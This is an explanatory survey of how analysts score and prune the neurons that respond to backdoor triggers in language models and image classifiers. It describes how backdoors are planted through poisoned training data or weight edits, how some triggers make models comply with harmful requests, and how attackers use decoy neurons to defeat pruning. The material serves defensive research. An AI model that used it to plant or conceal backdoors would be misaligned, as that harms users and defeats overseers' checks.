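# Neuron-sensitivity analysis: finding the units in a transformer that respond to a backdoor trigger

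## Backdoor triggers, neurons and pruning: the basic concepts

Neuron-sensitivity analysis is a group of methods for finding the parts of a neural network that respond to a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the model otherwise behaves normally. The analysis scores each internal component by how strongly it responds to the trigger, and an engineer uses the scores to choose components to remove, weaken or rewrite. Researchers developed the approach on image classifiers and later applied it to language models. A persistent difficulty is that a component can respond to the trigger every time without helping to cause the backdoor behaviour.

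### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by slipping text into its training data, without access to the model itself. The Gaperon models, a suite of English-French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, contain a harmless example. *Gaperon* (Godey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers planted it as test material for other researchers. The trigger is a phrase of three Latin words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The developers scattered 25,600 poisoned samples through the training data, each consisting of natural English text followed by the trigger and a continuation in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reprints one sample, in which an English notice about a meeting for broadband providers is partway through a list of organisations when the trigger appears, and the list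 continues in French with "écoles". A language model learns to predict the next word, so these samples teach it that French follows the trigger. Each sample appeared only once in training, among trillions of words of other text. On 1,000 new English documents with the trigger added, the 8-billion-parameter model still switched to French 98.9% of the time, and the smallest model 91.2%.

Far fewer poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A defender is therefore unlikely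 to notice the poison by reading samples of the data, and has to examine the model.

The other route is to directly edit the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists BadEdit, a method that plants backdoors this way. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, point out that many existing detectors struggle with such edits because they look for traces in the small add-on modules that parameter-efficient fine-tuning produces, and a direct edit leaves none there.

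Triggers can be ordinary text. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models whose triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and any mention of a particular public figure. When triggered, some of the models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. A trigger can also be broader than the attacker intended. One model that learned its backdoor from phrases for Joe Biden also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", on up to 97% of prompts.

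### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each of the model's layers adds to the residual stream twice. First, attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions and add it to the stream. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP, does a calculation on each position separately and adds the result. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next.

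Gaperon-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position, and it splits the trigger into nine tokens (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*). A feed-forward block handles one position at a time, so only attention can bring the nine tokens together at the last position. Some component then has to raise the scores of French words there.

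Every component adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting anything, so an analyst can isolate one component's contribution, remove it, and see what changes.

The smallest component in common use for this purpose is the MLP neuron. A feed-forward block contains thousands of them. In the models that later sections treat as chat models, a neuron adds the following vector to the residual stream:

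silu(g·x) (p·x) u

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one position, rescaled to a standard size before it enters the block. The other three vectors are specific to the neuron and are learned during training.

- The gate vector g determines where the neuron is active. The dot product g·x is large when x points in the direction of g. The function silu(z) equals z/(1+e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.
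- The read vector p determines what the neuron measures once the gate is open. The value of p·x can be positive or negative.
- The output vector u is the direction in which the neuron pushes the residual stream, for instance towards the scores of French words.

Suppose that g·x is 3 and p·x is 2. Then silu(3) is about 2.86, and the neuron adds about 5.7 times u. If g·x falls to −10, silu(g·x) is about −0.0005 and the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever p·x is. The neuron's activation is the number silu(g·x)(p·x), and most sensitivity scores start from it. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the same definition. Gated neurons are the norm in the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). Traditional activation functions such as ReLU have no gate and act on a single dot product.

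In *Kolpona*, Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) wrote neurons by hand to correct a small model's bad habits in hardware-design code. Each neuron's gate opened only where a habit began, and its output vector shifted the scores of chosen tokens. Changing 16 neurons raised the share of benchmark tasks that the model solved at the first attempt from 31.7% to 55.4%. The purpose was benign, but a backdoor also pushes a model towards a particular output in a particular context. Farazi and colleagues proved that such a neuron has almost no effect when its gate is closed. If g·x is at or below −τ, for any τ of at least 1, the vector it adds is no longer than τe^(−τ) |p·x| ‖u‖, which shrinks exponentially as τ grows. Their method skipped any habit that no single direction in x could distinguish from ordinary text, because one neuron can recognise only what the layers below have already made recognisable.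 The hand-written neurons show that such a compact mechanism is possible, but they are not evidence that training stores a backdoor so compactly.

An analyst can score other units in the same way. Each attention head makes a separate contribution, because the layer's output is a sum with one term per head. A feature is a finer unit, one of the directions in a large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few of these directions. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the rebuilt vector as b + Σ hⱼdⱼ, where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how active the feature is. On any given input, hⱼ is zero for most features. Researchers use features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Below, "unit" covers neurons,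 heads, features and whole blocks.

### Removing a unit and judging the repair

Pruning removes a unit permanently by setting its weights to zero. Damping multiplies them by a factor α between 0 and 1, which preserves part of the unit's effect and is a sensible compromise if the unit is also useful. The size of the reduction depends on which weights are scaled. Halving u alone halves the neuron's contribution, while halving g, p and u together cuts it to about an eighth when the gate is wide open.

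Researchers usually measure whether a repair has worked by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the attacker's behaviour. This is easy to count when the attack makes the model switch languages. Other attacks need a judge. Hughes and colleagues use a simple text match when the attack makes a model label harmful prompts "safe", but another language model when the attack makes answers hostile in tone. The accuracy of an ASR therefore depends on the judge, and figures for different attacks are hard to compare.

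The ASR also needs a baseline. One of the Gemma-3-12B models in ToxScreen answered 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but it also answered 45% without the trigger, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points. Souly and colleagues report the ASR alongside how often the model behaves normally with no trigger and how often it does so with a phrase that resembles the trigger.

Even a well-measured ASR cannot establish that a repair is good. If an engineer pruned half of Gaperon's neurons and the model then produced only noise, its ASR would be zero because it would no longer write French after the trigger. A repair must therefore also pass on clean-task performance, meaning accuracy on ordinary tasks without the trigger, usually measured with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The choice of test matters because a model that had lost all its French would also have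 an ASR of zero, and a test in English would not reveal the damage. Damaging a model does not always lower its ASR, and Hughes and colleagues saw the ASR of some badly damaged models go up.

### What the defender knows

Antoun and colleagues knew the exact trigger, which is the easiest case for a defender. A defender who knows the trigger can run the same prompt with and without it, record every unit's activation both times, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The defender can then remove a unit and count how often the French output still appears. All the measurements in the following sections are possible in this case.

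Few defenders outside a laboratory have this. Hughes and colleagues describe an auditor who receives a model's weights after the attacker has deleted the poisoned data. The auditor knows which behaviour would be alarming, but doesn't have the trigger or a trustworthy version of the same model for comparison, and can't be certain that anything is wrong. They consider the stronger assumptions of earlier work unrealistic. Li and colleagues also assume that the defender has the weights but not the trigger or the training data.

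A defender who knows only which behaviour they fear must find the trigger, or a substitute for it, before measuring any unit's response to it. Hughes and colleagues tried two approaches. In the first, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them all by ASR. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a real defender could not be sure that the trigger was among the candidates, and a phrase of several words has far too many possible forms to try in turn. In the second, they used three search methods based on the model's gradients, none of which ever found the trigger. The searches instead produced strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. This is a serious problem for neuron scoring, because if such a string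 replaces the trigger, the highest scores may go to neurons involved in compliance in general rather than in the backdoor.

A defender who has clean data but no trigger can do less. They can see which units stay idle on ordinary inputs and check that a repair has done no harm, but they cannot observe how units respond to the trigger. A defender with a clean reference model can compare its weights or activations with those of the suspect model, but the differences will include everything else that changed in training as well as the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by training a twin of each backdoored model on the same data without the poison, which only someone who made the backdoor can do.

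### The concentration hypothesis

Pruning can work only if the backdoor occupies few units and the model can perform its ordinary tasks without them. The usual reasoning, as Hughes and colleagues describe it, is that general abilities come from long training on varied text, which spreads them redundantly over many components, whereas a backdoor comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples and may form a small circuit of its own. Li and colleagues make the strong claim that intervening on 0.1% of neurons is enough to disable a backdoor.

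The reasoning is plausible but has gaps. It assumes that the attacker plants the backdoor in a late, narrow round of training, whereas the Gaperon samples were spread through the main training run. A backdoor might also be spread over thousands of neurons that each contribute a little, so that no cut-off score would separate them from the rest. Even a compact backdoor might be impossible to remove without damaging the model's other abilities. Lasnier and colleagues argue that the Latin phrase switches on the components that the model uses for all its French. If they are right, removing those components would also remove the model's French.

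Pruning by sensitivity score also requires that the high-scoring units cause the backdoor behaviour. Antoun and colleagues distinguish two roles that can look the same in a score. A detector is a unit whose activity reliably distinguishes triggered inputs from untriggered ones. A causal handle is a unit whose removal suppresses the behaviour, or whose activation produces it. A neuron that responds to any Latin text would be active on every prompt containing the Gaperon trigger and would score highly against plain English prompts. Yet it might respond the same way in a model with no backdoor, and pruning it might have no effect on the switch to French.

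## How a neuron's response to a trigger is scored

Sensitivity scores measure either how much a neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears or how much the neuron contributes to the model's output. The two measures can rank neurons in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. Three neurons each add their activation, multiplied by a fixed output weight, to the logit of a target token, such as a French word. A logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability.

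| Neuron | Activation without trigger | Activation with trigger | Output weight | Contribution without trigger | Contribution with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.205 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The contributions add up to 4.605 without the trigger and 6.905 with it, so the trigger raises the logit by 2.3. Neuron B accounts for 2.1 of that rise and A for 0.2. C accounts for none of it, although C contributes more to the logit than A and B together.

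### Changes in activation

The simplest score is the activation difference:

D = (mean activation on triggered prompts) − (mean activation on comparison prompts)

For this single pair of prompts, D is 4.0 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. The calculation takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) per prompt, which gives the activations of every unit. Analysts usually rank units by the absolute value of D, because a neuron whose activation falls under the trigger may matter as much as one whose activation rises. DeCNIP, the defence by Li and colleagues, applies a threshold to changes of this kind.

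The typical error with D is a high score for a neuron like A, which reacts strongly but changes almost nothing. This happens because D leaves out the output weight. D also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a gated neuron's read vector p by ten and dividing its output vector u by ten would leave the model's outputs unchanged but make D ten times larger.

Two variants of the score remove the dependence on scale. The relative difference divides |D| by the size of the mean activation on comparison prompts, which gives 40 for A and 3.5 for B. This score can be misleadingly high when a neuron is nearly silent without the trigger. A rise from 0.001 to 0.05 scores 49, more than A. The standardised difference divides D by the standard deviation of the activation from prompt to prompt. If this is 2.0 for A and 0.1 for B, A scores 2 and B scores 7. B comes first only by luck, because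 the score still does not include the output weight. It measures how reliably a neuron's activation distinguishes the two sets of prompts, so a tiny but very regular change can score highly.

Antoun and colleagues measure reliability more directly, by treating each sparse-autoencoder feature as a yes-or-no test for the trigger. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts. F1 combines them:

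F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature in the last layer of Gaperon-8B fired on 95% of triggered prompts (its recall), but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts (its precision) and the rest were on control text, so its F1 was 32%. The feature mostly promotes common French words, which explains why it fires so often on control text.

F1 takes no more computation than D, but its value depends on the mix of inputs. A unit that fires on 95% of triggered inputs and 1% of controls has a precision of 99% if the two sets are the same size, and 19% if there are 400 controls for every triggered input. Neuron C does not respond to the trigger at all, but with a firing threshold of 0.5 it fires on every input, so on two sets of equal size its recall is 100%, its precision 50% and its F1 67%. F1 also requires choosing a threshold. Zero suits sparse-autoencoder features,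 which are exactly zero on most inputs, but not gated neurons, which are almost never exactly zero.

### Ablation to zero and to the untriggered value

Ablation measures contribution by intervening. The analyst fixes a unit's activation at a reference value r, runs the model again and records the change in some measure L of the behaviour, such as the target logit:

effect = L(original activation) − L(activation set to r)

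The activation difference ranks A first. Zero-ablation (r = 0) gives effects of 0.205 for A, 2.7 for B and 4.0 for C, so it ranks C first. Setting r to the activation on the same prompt without the trigger gives 0.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 0 for C, so it ranks B first.

Each ranking correctly measures something different. Neuron A changes most, which could help an auditor recognise triggered inputs. The French word depends most on neuron C, with or without the trigger. Pruning C would lower the triggered logit from 6.905 to 2.905, below its normal level, and might well stop the attack, but it would also lower the word's logit by 4.0 in every other context where C is active. The trigger has its effect through neuron B, so B is the natural target for a repair.

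A defender needs both replacement and zero-ablation, because pruning sets a neuron to zero rather than to its untriggered value. Replacement identifies B as the route for the trigger's effect. Zero-ablation predicts that pruning B would lower the triggered logit by 2.7 and the untriggered logit by 0.6.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and lists other reference values, including the mean activation, the activation on a contrasting input and the constant that least harms the model's predictions. Setting a unit to a value it rarely takes may also disturb later layers, so that the output changes because the model is malfunctioning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three reference values in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that the overall pattern was the same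 with each, but the size of the effect varied greatly. For neurons linked to language tasks, accuracy fell by 19.6 points when the activations came from a contrasting input and by 6.2 points when they were set to their mean. The contrasting value does more damage because it carries information that points to the wrong answer.

The choice matters little for neurons whose activation is normally near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) repeated a zero-ablation experiment with the mean as the reference value. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose mean activations were almost zero. In GPT-2, whose means often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. But the experiment used one mean for all the units in a model, so it did not test a neuron like C, whose resting value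 is far from the average.

Other comparisons do not agree on the best ablation method. When *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B, replacing their activations with randomly resampled values did far more damage than replacing them with zero or the mean. In reward models, which score the answers of other models, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zero-ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results. For a backdoor, taking the replacement value from a matched prompt without the trigger is easier to justify than any of these, because everything else in the prompt stays the same. The effect then measures how much of the behaviour disappears if this unit alone behaves as though the trigger were absent.

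Exact ablation takes a lot of compute because every unit needs its own forward pass on every prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each position separately and finds 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on one 1,024-token prompt, so testing them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

### Gradient estimates of ablation

A gradient gives an estimate of the same effects for all units at once. It measures how fast L changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass, a calculation that works from the output back through the layers, yields it for every unit. The estimate follows from a Taylor expansion. If a is a unit's activation, then

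L(0) = L(a) − a × ∂L/∂a + ½a² × L″(ξ)

where L″ is the second derivative and ξ is some value between 0 and a. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives

L(a) − L(0) ≈ a × ∂L/∂a

The left side is the effect of zero-ablation and the right side is gradient times activation. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues derived this score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) to make image classifiers smaller. They removed the units with the lowest scores because those units contributed least to the task. A backdoor defender instead computes the score on triggered prompts and removes the units with the highest scores.

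In the three-neuron example the logit is a weighted sum, so each gradient is simply the output weight and the estimate is exact: 0.205, 2.7 and 4.0. It also shares the weakness of zero-ablation, and ranks C first. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation, instead of by the activation itself, gives an estimate of replacement by the untriggered value:

L(a) − L(a₀) ≈ (a − a₀) × ∂L/∂a

Here a₀ is the activation without the trigger. This method is called attribution patching, and it gives 0.2, 2.1 and 0. According to Kramár and colleagues, it requires two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many units the model has. They also take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that a unit's positive effects on some prompts don't cancel out its negative effects on others.

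The typical error comes from the dropped term. A gradient describes only the effect of a small change to the current activation, but ablation can change it a lot. Kramár and colleagues found two ways a unit with a real effect can receive a score near zero. One is saturation, which occurs when an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, so that a small change makes no difference but a large one would. The other is cancellation, which can occur when a unit's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers have opposite signs and similar sizes, so that a small error in estimating one can remove most of the estimated total.

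*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patching for the five components with the largest true effects. The average error, as a share of the full range of true effects, ran from 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on a test of factual recall. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the estimate, so a defender who pruned the top twenty by estimate would have missed it.

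Most of the error came from the layers after the component, and very little from the component's own activation function, so a correction has to include the response of the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term of the expansion, which takes one more backward pass per component. On one of the Llama tasks, this reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the calculation into five steps reduced it to under 4%. The single-step correction can increase the error when the change in activation is very large. On one task with the small model Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. It is more dependable to shortlist units using the gradient scores, which take little compute, and then patch those units exactly. This eliminates false positives but does not recover units that the gradient scores missed.

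### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for the inputs of a network, and the same formula works for internal units:

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂L(b + t(a − b))/∂aᵢ dt

In this formula, a is the list of actual activations, b is the list of baseline activations, and all the activations move together from b to a as t goes from 0 to 1.

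"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, although setting x to zero would lower the output by 1. The integrated gradient averages the slope along the path from x = 0 to x = 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies that average by 2 to give the correct answer of 1. In general, the scores of all the units on the path add up to the difference in L between its two ends, a property called completeness.

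Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but does not ensure that it is divided usefully among the neurons. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two numbers, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it determines the output along the whole path. Yet setting either number to zero would make the output zero. So if a backdoor works only when two neurons are both active, the method may give a score of zero to one of them, even though removing that neuron would disable the backdoor.

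If all the units move along the path together, the calculation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Moving one unit at a time takes far more computation. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of GPU time per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model, with ten steps per head. Moving units separately also has little benefit, because when only one unit moves, the integral equals the exact effect of changing that unit from its baseline to its actual value, which one additional forward pass would measure directly.

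*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied the method to individual neurons, scoring each one by moving its activation from zero to its actual value and adding up the changes in the probability of a correct factual answer. A backdoor defender can use the untriggered activations as the baseline instead, so that the scores divide the trigger's effect among the neurons. With that baseline, C again scores zero.

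### Activation patching and the recovery percentage

Activation patching copies a unit's activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the analyst stores its activations. The corrupted run uses an altered version of the prompt that no longer produces the behaviour. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with the stored one from the clean run. When patching is used to study a backdoor, the clean run is the one that contains the working trigger, whereas in the backdoor literature "clean" usually describes an input without a trigger.

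Kulumba and colleagues measure the behaviour by a logit difference, LD, which is the mean logit of a set of French tokens minus the mean logit of a set of English ones. They then calculate:

Recovery (%) = 100 × (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt)

A recovery of 0% means restoring the activation made no difference, and 100% means it brought back the whole preference for French. The three-neuron example can be scored the same way, using the target logit instead of LD and the prompt without the trigger as the corrupted run. Restoring B gives a recovery of (6.705 − 4.605) / (6.905 − 4.605), or 91%, while restoring A gives 9% and restoring C gives 0%. These percentages add up to 100 only because the example is linear. In a real model, they can exceed 100 or fall below zero.

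The reverse operation, which removes a neuron's contribution by putting its corrupted activation into the clean run, can give a different result. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to cause the switch to French. Restoring one recovers the behaviour completely, but removing one has no effect because the other still causes the switch. If the switch requires both neurons, removing either stops it, and restoring only one has no effect. Removal is closer to what a defender intends to do, but when neurons are redundant, it shows their effect only if they are removed together.

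Exact patching takes as many runs as exact ablation, one per unit per prompt, but its typical error comes from how the analyst damages the prompt. A common method adds random noise to the vectors that represent the chosen tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about a landmark's location. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as swapping did. They recommend swapping because noise can create inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

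Kulumba and colleagues saw the same problem in Gaperon. In six of ten cases, replacing the trigger with noise made the model write repeated characters, code fragments or other junk instead of English. They repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. For the layers they tested from layer 7 up, the results with noise and with common words agreed to within about three percentage points. In layer 3, restoring the activations at the last position recovered 1% of the behaviour with noise and 47% with common words. A low recovery score in an early layer may therefore mean only that the noise stopped later layers from using the signal.

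### The choice of comparison inputs

Most of these scores compare triggered prompts with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which false positives remain. The obvious baseline is the same prompt without the trigger, which rules out neurons that are active because of the prompt's subject and neurons like C that are active regardless. But adding "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" to an English text also makes it longer, breaks off a sentence and introduces rare Latin words, so neurons that respond to any of these changes will look sensitive to the trigger.

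Scrambled triggers filter out most of these neurons. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens of the Latin phrase, which kept its length and individual tokens but destroyed the trigger. The model preferred French on 98% of triggered prompts and 12% of scrambled ones. A neuron that responds to a fragment of Latin in any order will be active on both versions, so the difference between its activations will be small.

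The shuffling has to break up the words. When Kulumba and colleagues kept the three words whole and changed only their order, four of the five new orders still caused the switch at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, caused it 70% of the time. If an analyst had used reordered words as a control, the neurons that carry the backdoor would have shown almost no difference, because the control usually triggers the backdoor too. Even with shuffled tokens, the remaining 12% will make some of those neurons look less specific than they are.

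A scrambled trigger usually leaves the model writing English, so comparing it with the real trigger also picks up every neuron involved in producing French. These neurons can be filtered out by also comparing against prompts that openly request the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues used requests for translation into the target language, together with random samples of pretraining text. A feature that also fires on "translate this into French" probably represents French, translation or following instructions. The pretraining text rules out features that are active in many kinds of document. Their controls did not include scrambled triggers, so a feature that responds to the Latin tokens in any order could still have a high F1.

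Each additional control makes the remaining units more specific to the trigger, but not necessarily more important to the behaviour. If Lasnier and colleagues are right that the trigger activates the model's ordinary French components, then a comparison with translation requests will discard some of the components that produce the French output. Leaving these out of a pruning list is sensible, but they may still contribute to the attack. The remaining units may be mostly ones that recognise the trigger, which is why Antoun and colleagues test every candidate by intervention before calling it a causal handle.

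### Scoring neurons without a planted trigger

All of these comparisons require a trigger, which a defender may not have. In that case, some defences for image classifiers perturb neurons directly and look for those that change the output most when perturbed. Integrated gradients also work without a trigger. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), Ali, Katz and colleagues applied them to ordinary chat models to find shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as a link between certain keywords and certain answers in multiple-choice questions. Like a backdoor, a shortcut produces a fixed response to a superficial cue, but nobody planted the shortcut or knows its cue.

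For each question, their measure L is the highest logit in the model's output, whichever answer it favours. They increase each neuron's gate weights from zero to their actual values and integrate the gradient of L along the way. When the gate weights are zero, g·x and silu(g·x) are also zero, so the neuron adds nothing at the baseline. They average the scores over ten questions. Scoring the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B took 4.7 seconds per question, which implies that the program increases the gate weights of many neurons at the same time.

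Ali and colleagues use both the scores and measured accuracy to decide which neurons to prune. They take one layer at a time, remove the highest-scoring 5% of its neurons, then 10%, and so on up to 40%, and keep the combination of layer and percentage that gives the best accuracy on the same ten questions. Choosing this combination therefore requires the correct answers to those questions, although scoring the neurons does not.

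Accuracy rose on every English-language task tested in four models, while removing random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The table gives some of the results as percentages. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and SST-5 contains sentences to grade on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

| Model | Task | Unpruned | Random neurons pruned | High-scoring neurons pruned |
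|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | BoolQ | 70.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | 44.9 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BoolQ | 75.2 | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | BoolQ | 86.1 | 86.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SST-5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 52.9 |

The choice among more than 200 combinations of layer and share held up on separate test data, although it was based on ten questions, which seem too few because they allow only eleven accuracy levels. In one case, pruning layer 10 of Llama-2 reduced the error from 20% to zero on the ten questions and from 11.1% to 6.5% on the test set. Across five random draws of ten questions, Llama-3.1's BoolQ accuracy averaged 82.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points. Ali and colleagues do not report whether they ran the same search for random pruning. If they did not, that could explain part of its poor performance.

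The results are weaker evidence that the neurons encode shortcuts. Ali and colleagues infer this from the higher accuracy and do not identify any particular cue that the pruned model stopped using. Pruning might instead have corrected a general bias towards one answer, such as "yes". They also chose and tested each pruned model on a single task, so any harm to its other abilities would not appear in the figures. The improvements also involved pruning many neurons. For Llama-3.1 on BoolQ, pruning 35% of a layer, or about 5,000 neurons, worked best, and every share they tested from 10% to 35% raised accuracy by more than five points.

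The most useful finding for backdoor work is that removing the highest-scoring neurons improved the answers in some layers and made them worse in others. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give high scores to any neuron that supports the model's preferred answer, including neurons like C that the model needs. Ali and colleagues could tell harmful neurons from necessary ones only by removing them and measuring accuracy. They could do this because they had questions that the model was visibly getting wrong. A defender who doesn't know a backdoored model's trigger has no such questions, because the model answers normally until the trigger appears.

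## Image classifiers: pruning dormant and perturbation-sensitive neurons

Most of the ideas that researchers later tried on transformers came from work on image classifiers. In these experiments, the defender usually has a suspect model and a small set of clean images but not the trigger. Without the trigger, the defender can't compare a neuron's activations on triggered and clean images, so each method looks for another way to tell backdoor neurons from ordinary ones.

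The models are convolutional networks. A neuron in a convolutional layer is a small filter of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, producing a grid of numbers called an activation map. Pruning the neuron removes the whole map. Most of these networks use ReLU, so a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input plus its bias (a constant) is negative. A neuron that stays at or near zero on clean images is called dormant.

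### Dormant neurons and Fine-Pruning

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note. They compared the average activations in the last convolutional layer on clean images and images with this trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others.

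Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this observation. They reasoned that a network which learns the attacker's behaviour without losing accuracy on its real task must have spare capacity. The backdoor is then likely to occupy neurons that the real task leaves idle, because changes there do not interfere with clean images. The defender can find idle neurons without a trigger:

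1. Run the clean images through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Prune the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoored networks, pruning only the last convolutional layer. In a face recogniser, a certain pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one particular person. In a recogniser of spoken digits, a noise pattern turned each digit into the next one. In a traffic-sign detector, a Post-it note made the network misclassify the sign, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Pruning had roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that were inactive on all inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the ASR fell sharply. Finally, it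 removed neurons that the real task needed, and clean accuracy fell. When the defender stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The backdoors failed only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. The sharp fall in attack success is good evidence that some dormant neurons caused the attacker's behaviour, but the ranking does little to identify which ones. It measures inactivity on clean images, and many of the inactive neurons had nothing to do with the trigger.

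An attacker who expects this defence can defeat it. Liu and colleagues trained networks in which the backdoor shared its neurons with the real task, while the dormant neurons served as decoys that pruning removed first. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the ASR fell. In the speech recogniser, reducing the ASR to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. A backdoor can share neurons with the real task because a ReLU neuron can carry information in how strongly it activates as well as in whether it activates. A backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that are normally active.

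Liu and colleagues therefore added fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean images. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because gradient descent hardly changes neurons that are dormant on every training image. Pruning removes those neurons, and fine-tuning can change the weights of active neurons if the attacker has moved the backdoor into them. The table gives the ASR in percent.

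| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | anticipates pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | ordinary | 77 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Speech | anticipates pruning | 78 | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | anticipates pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and sometimes rose. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack.

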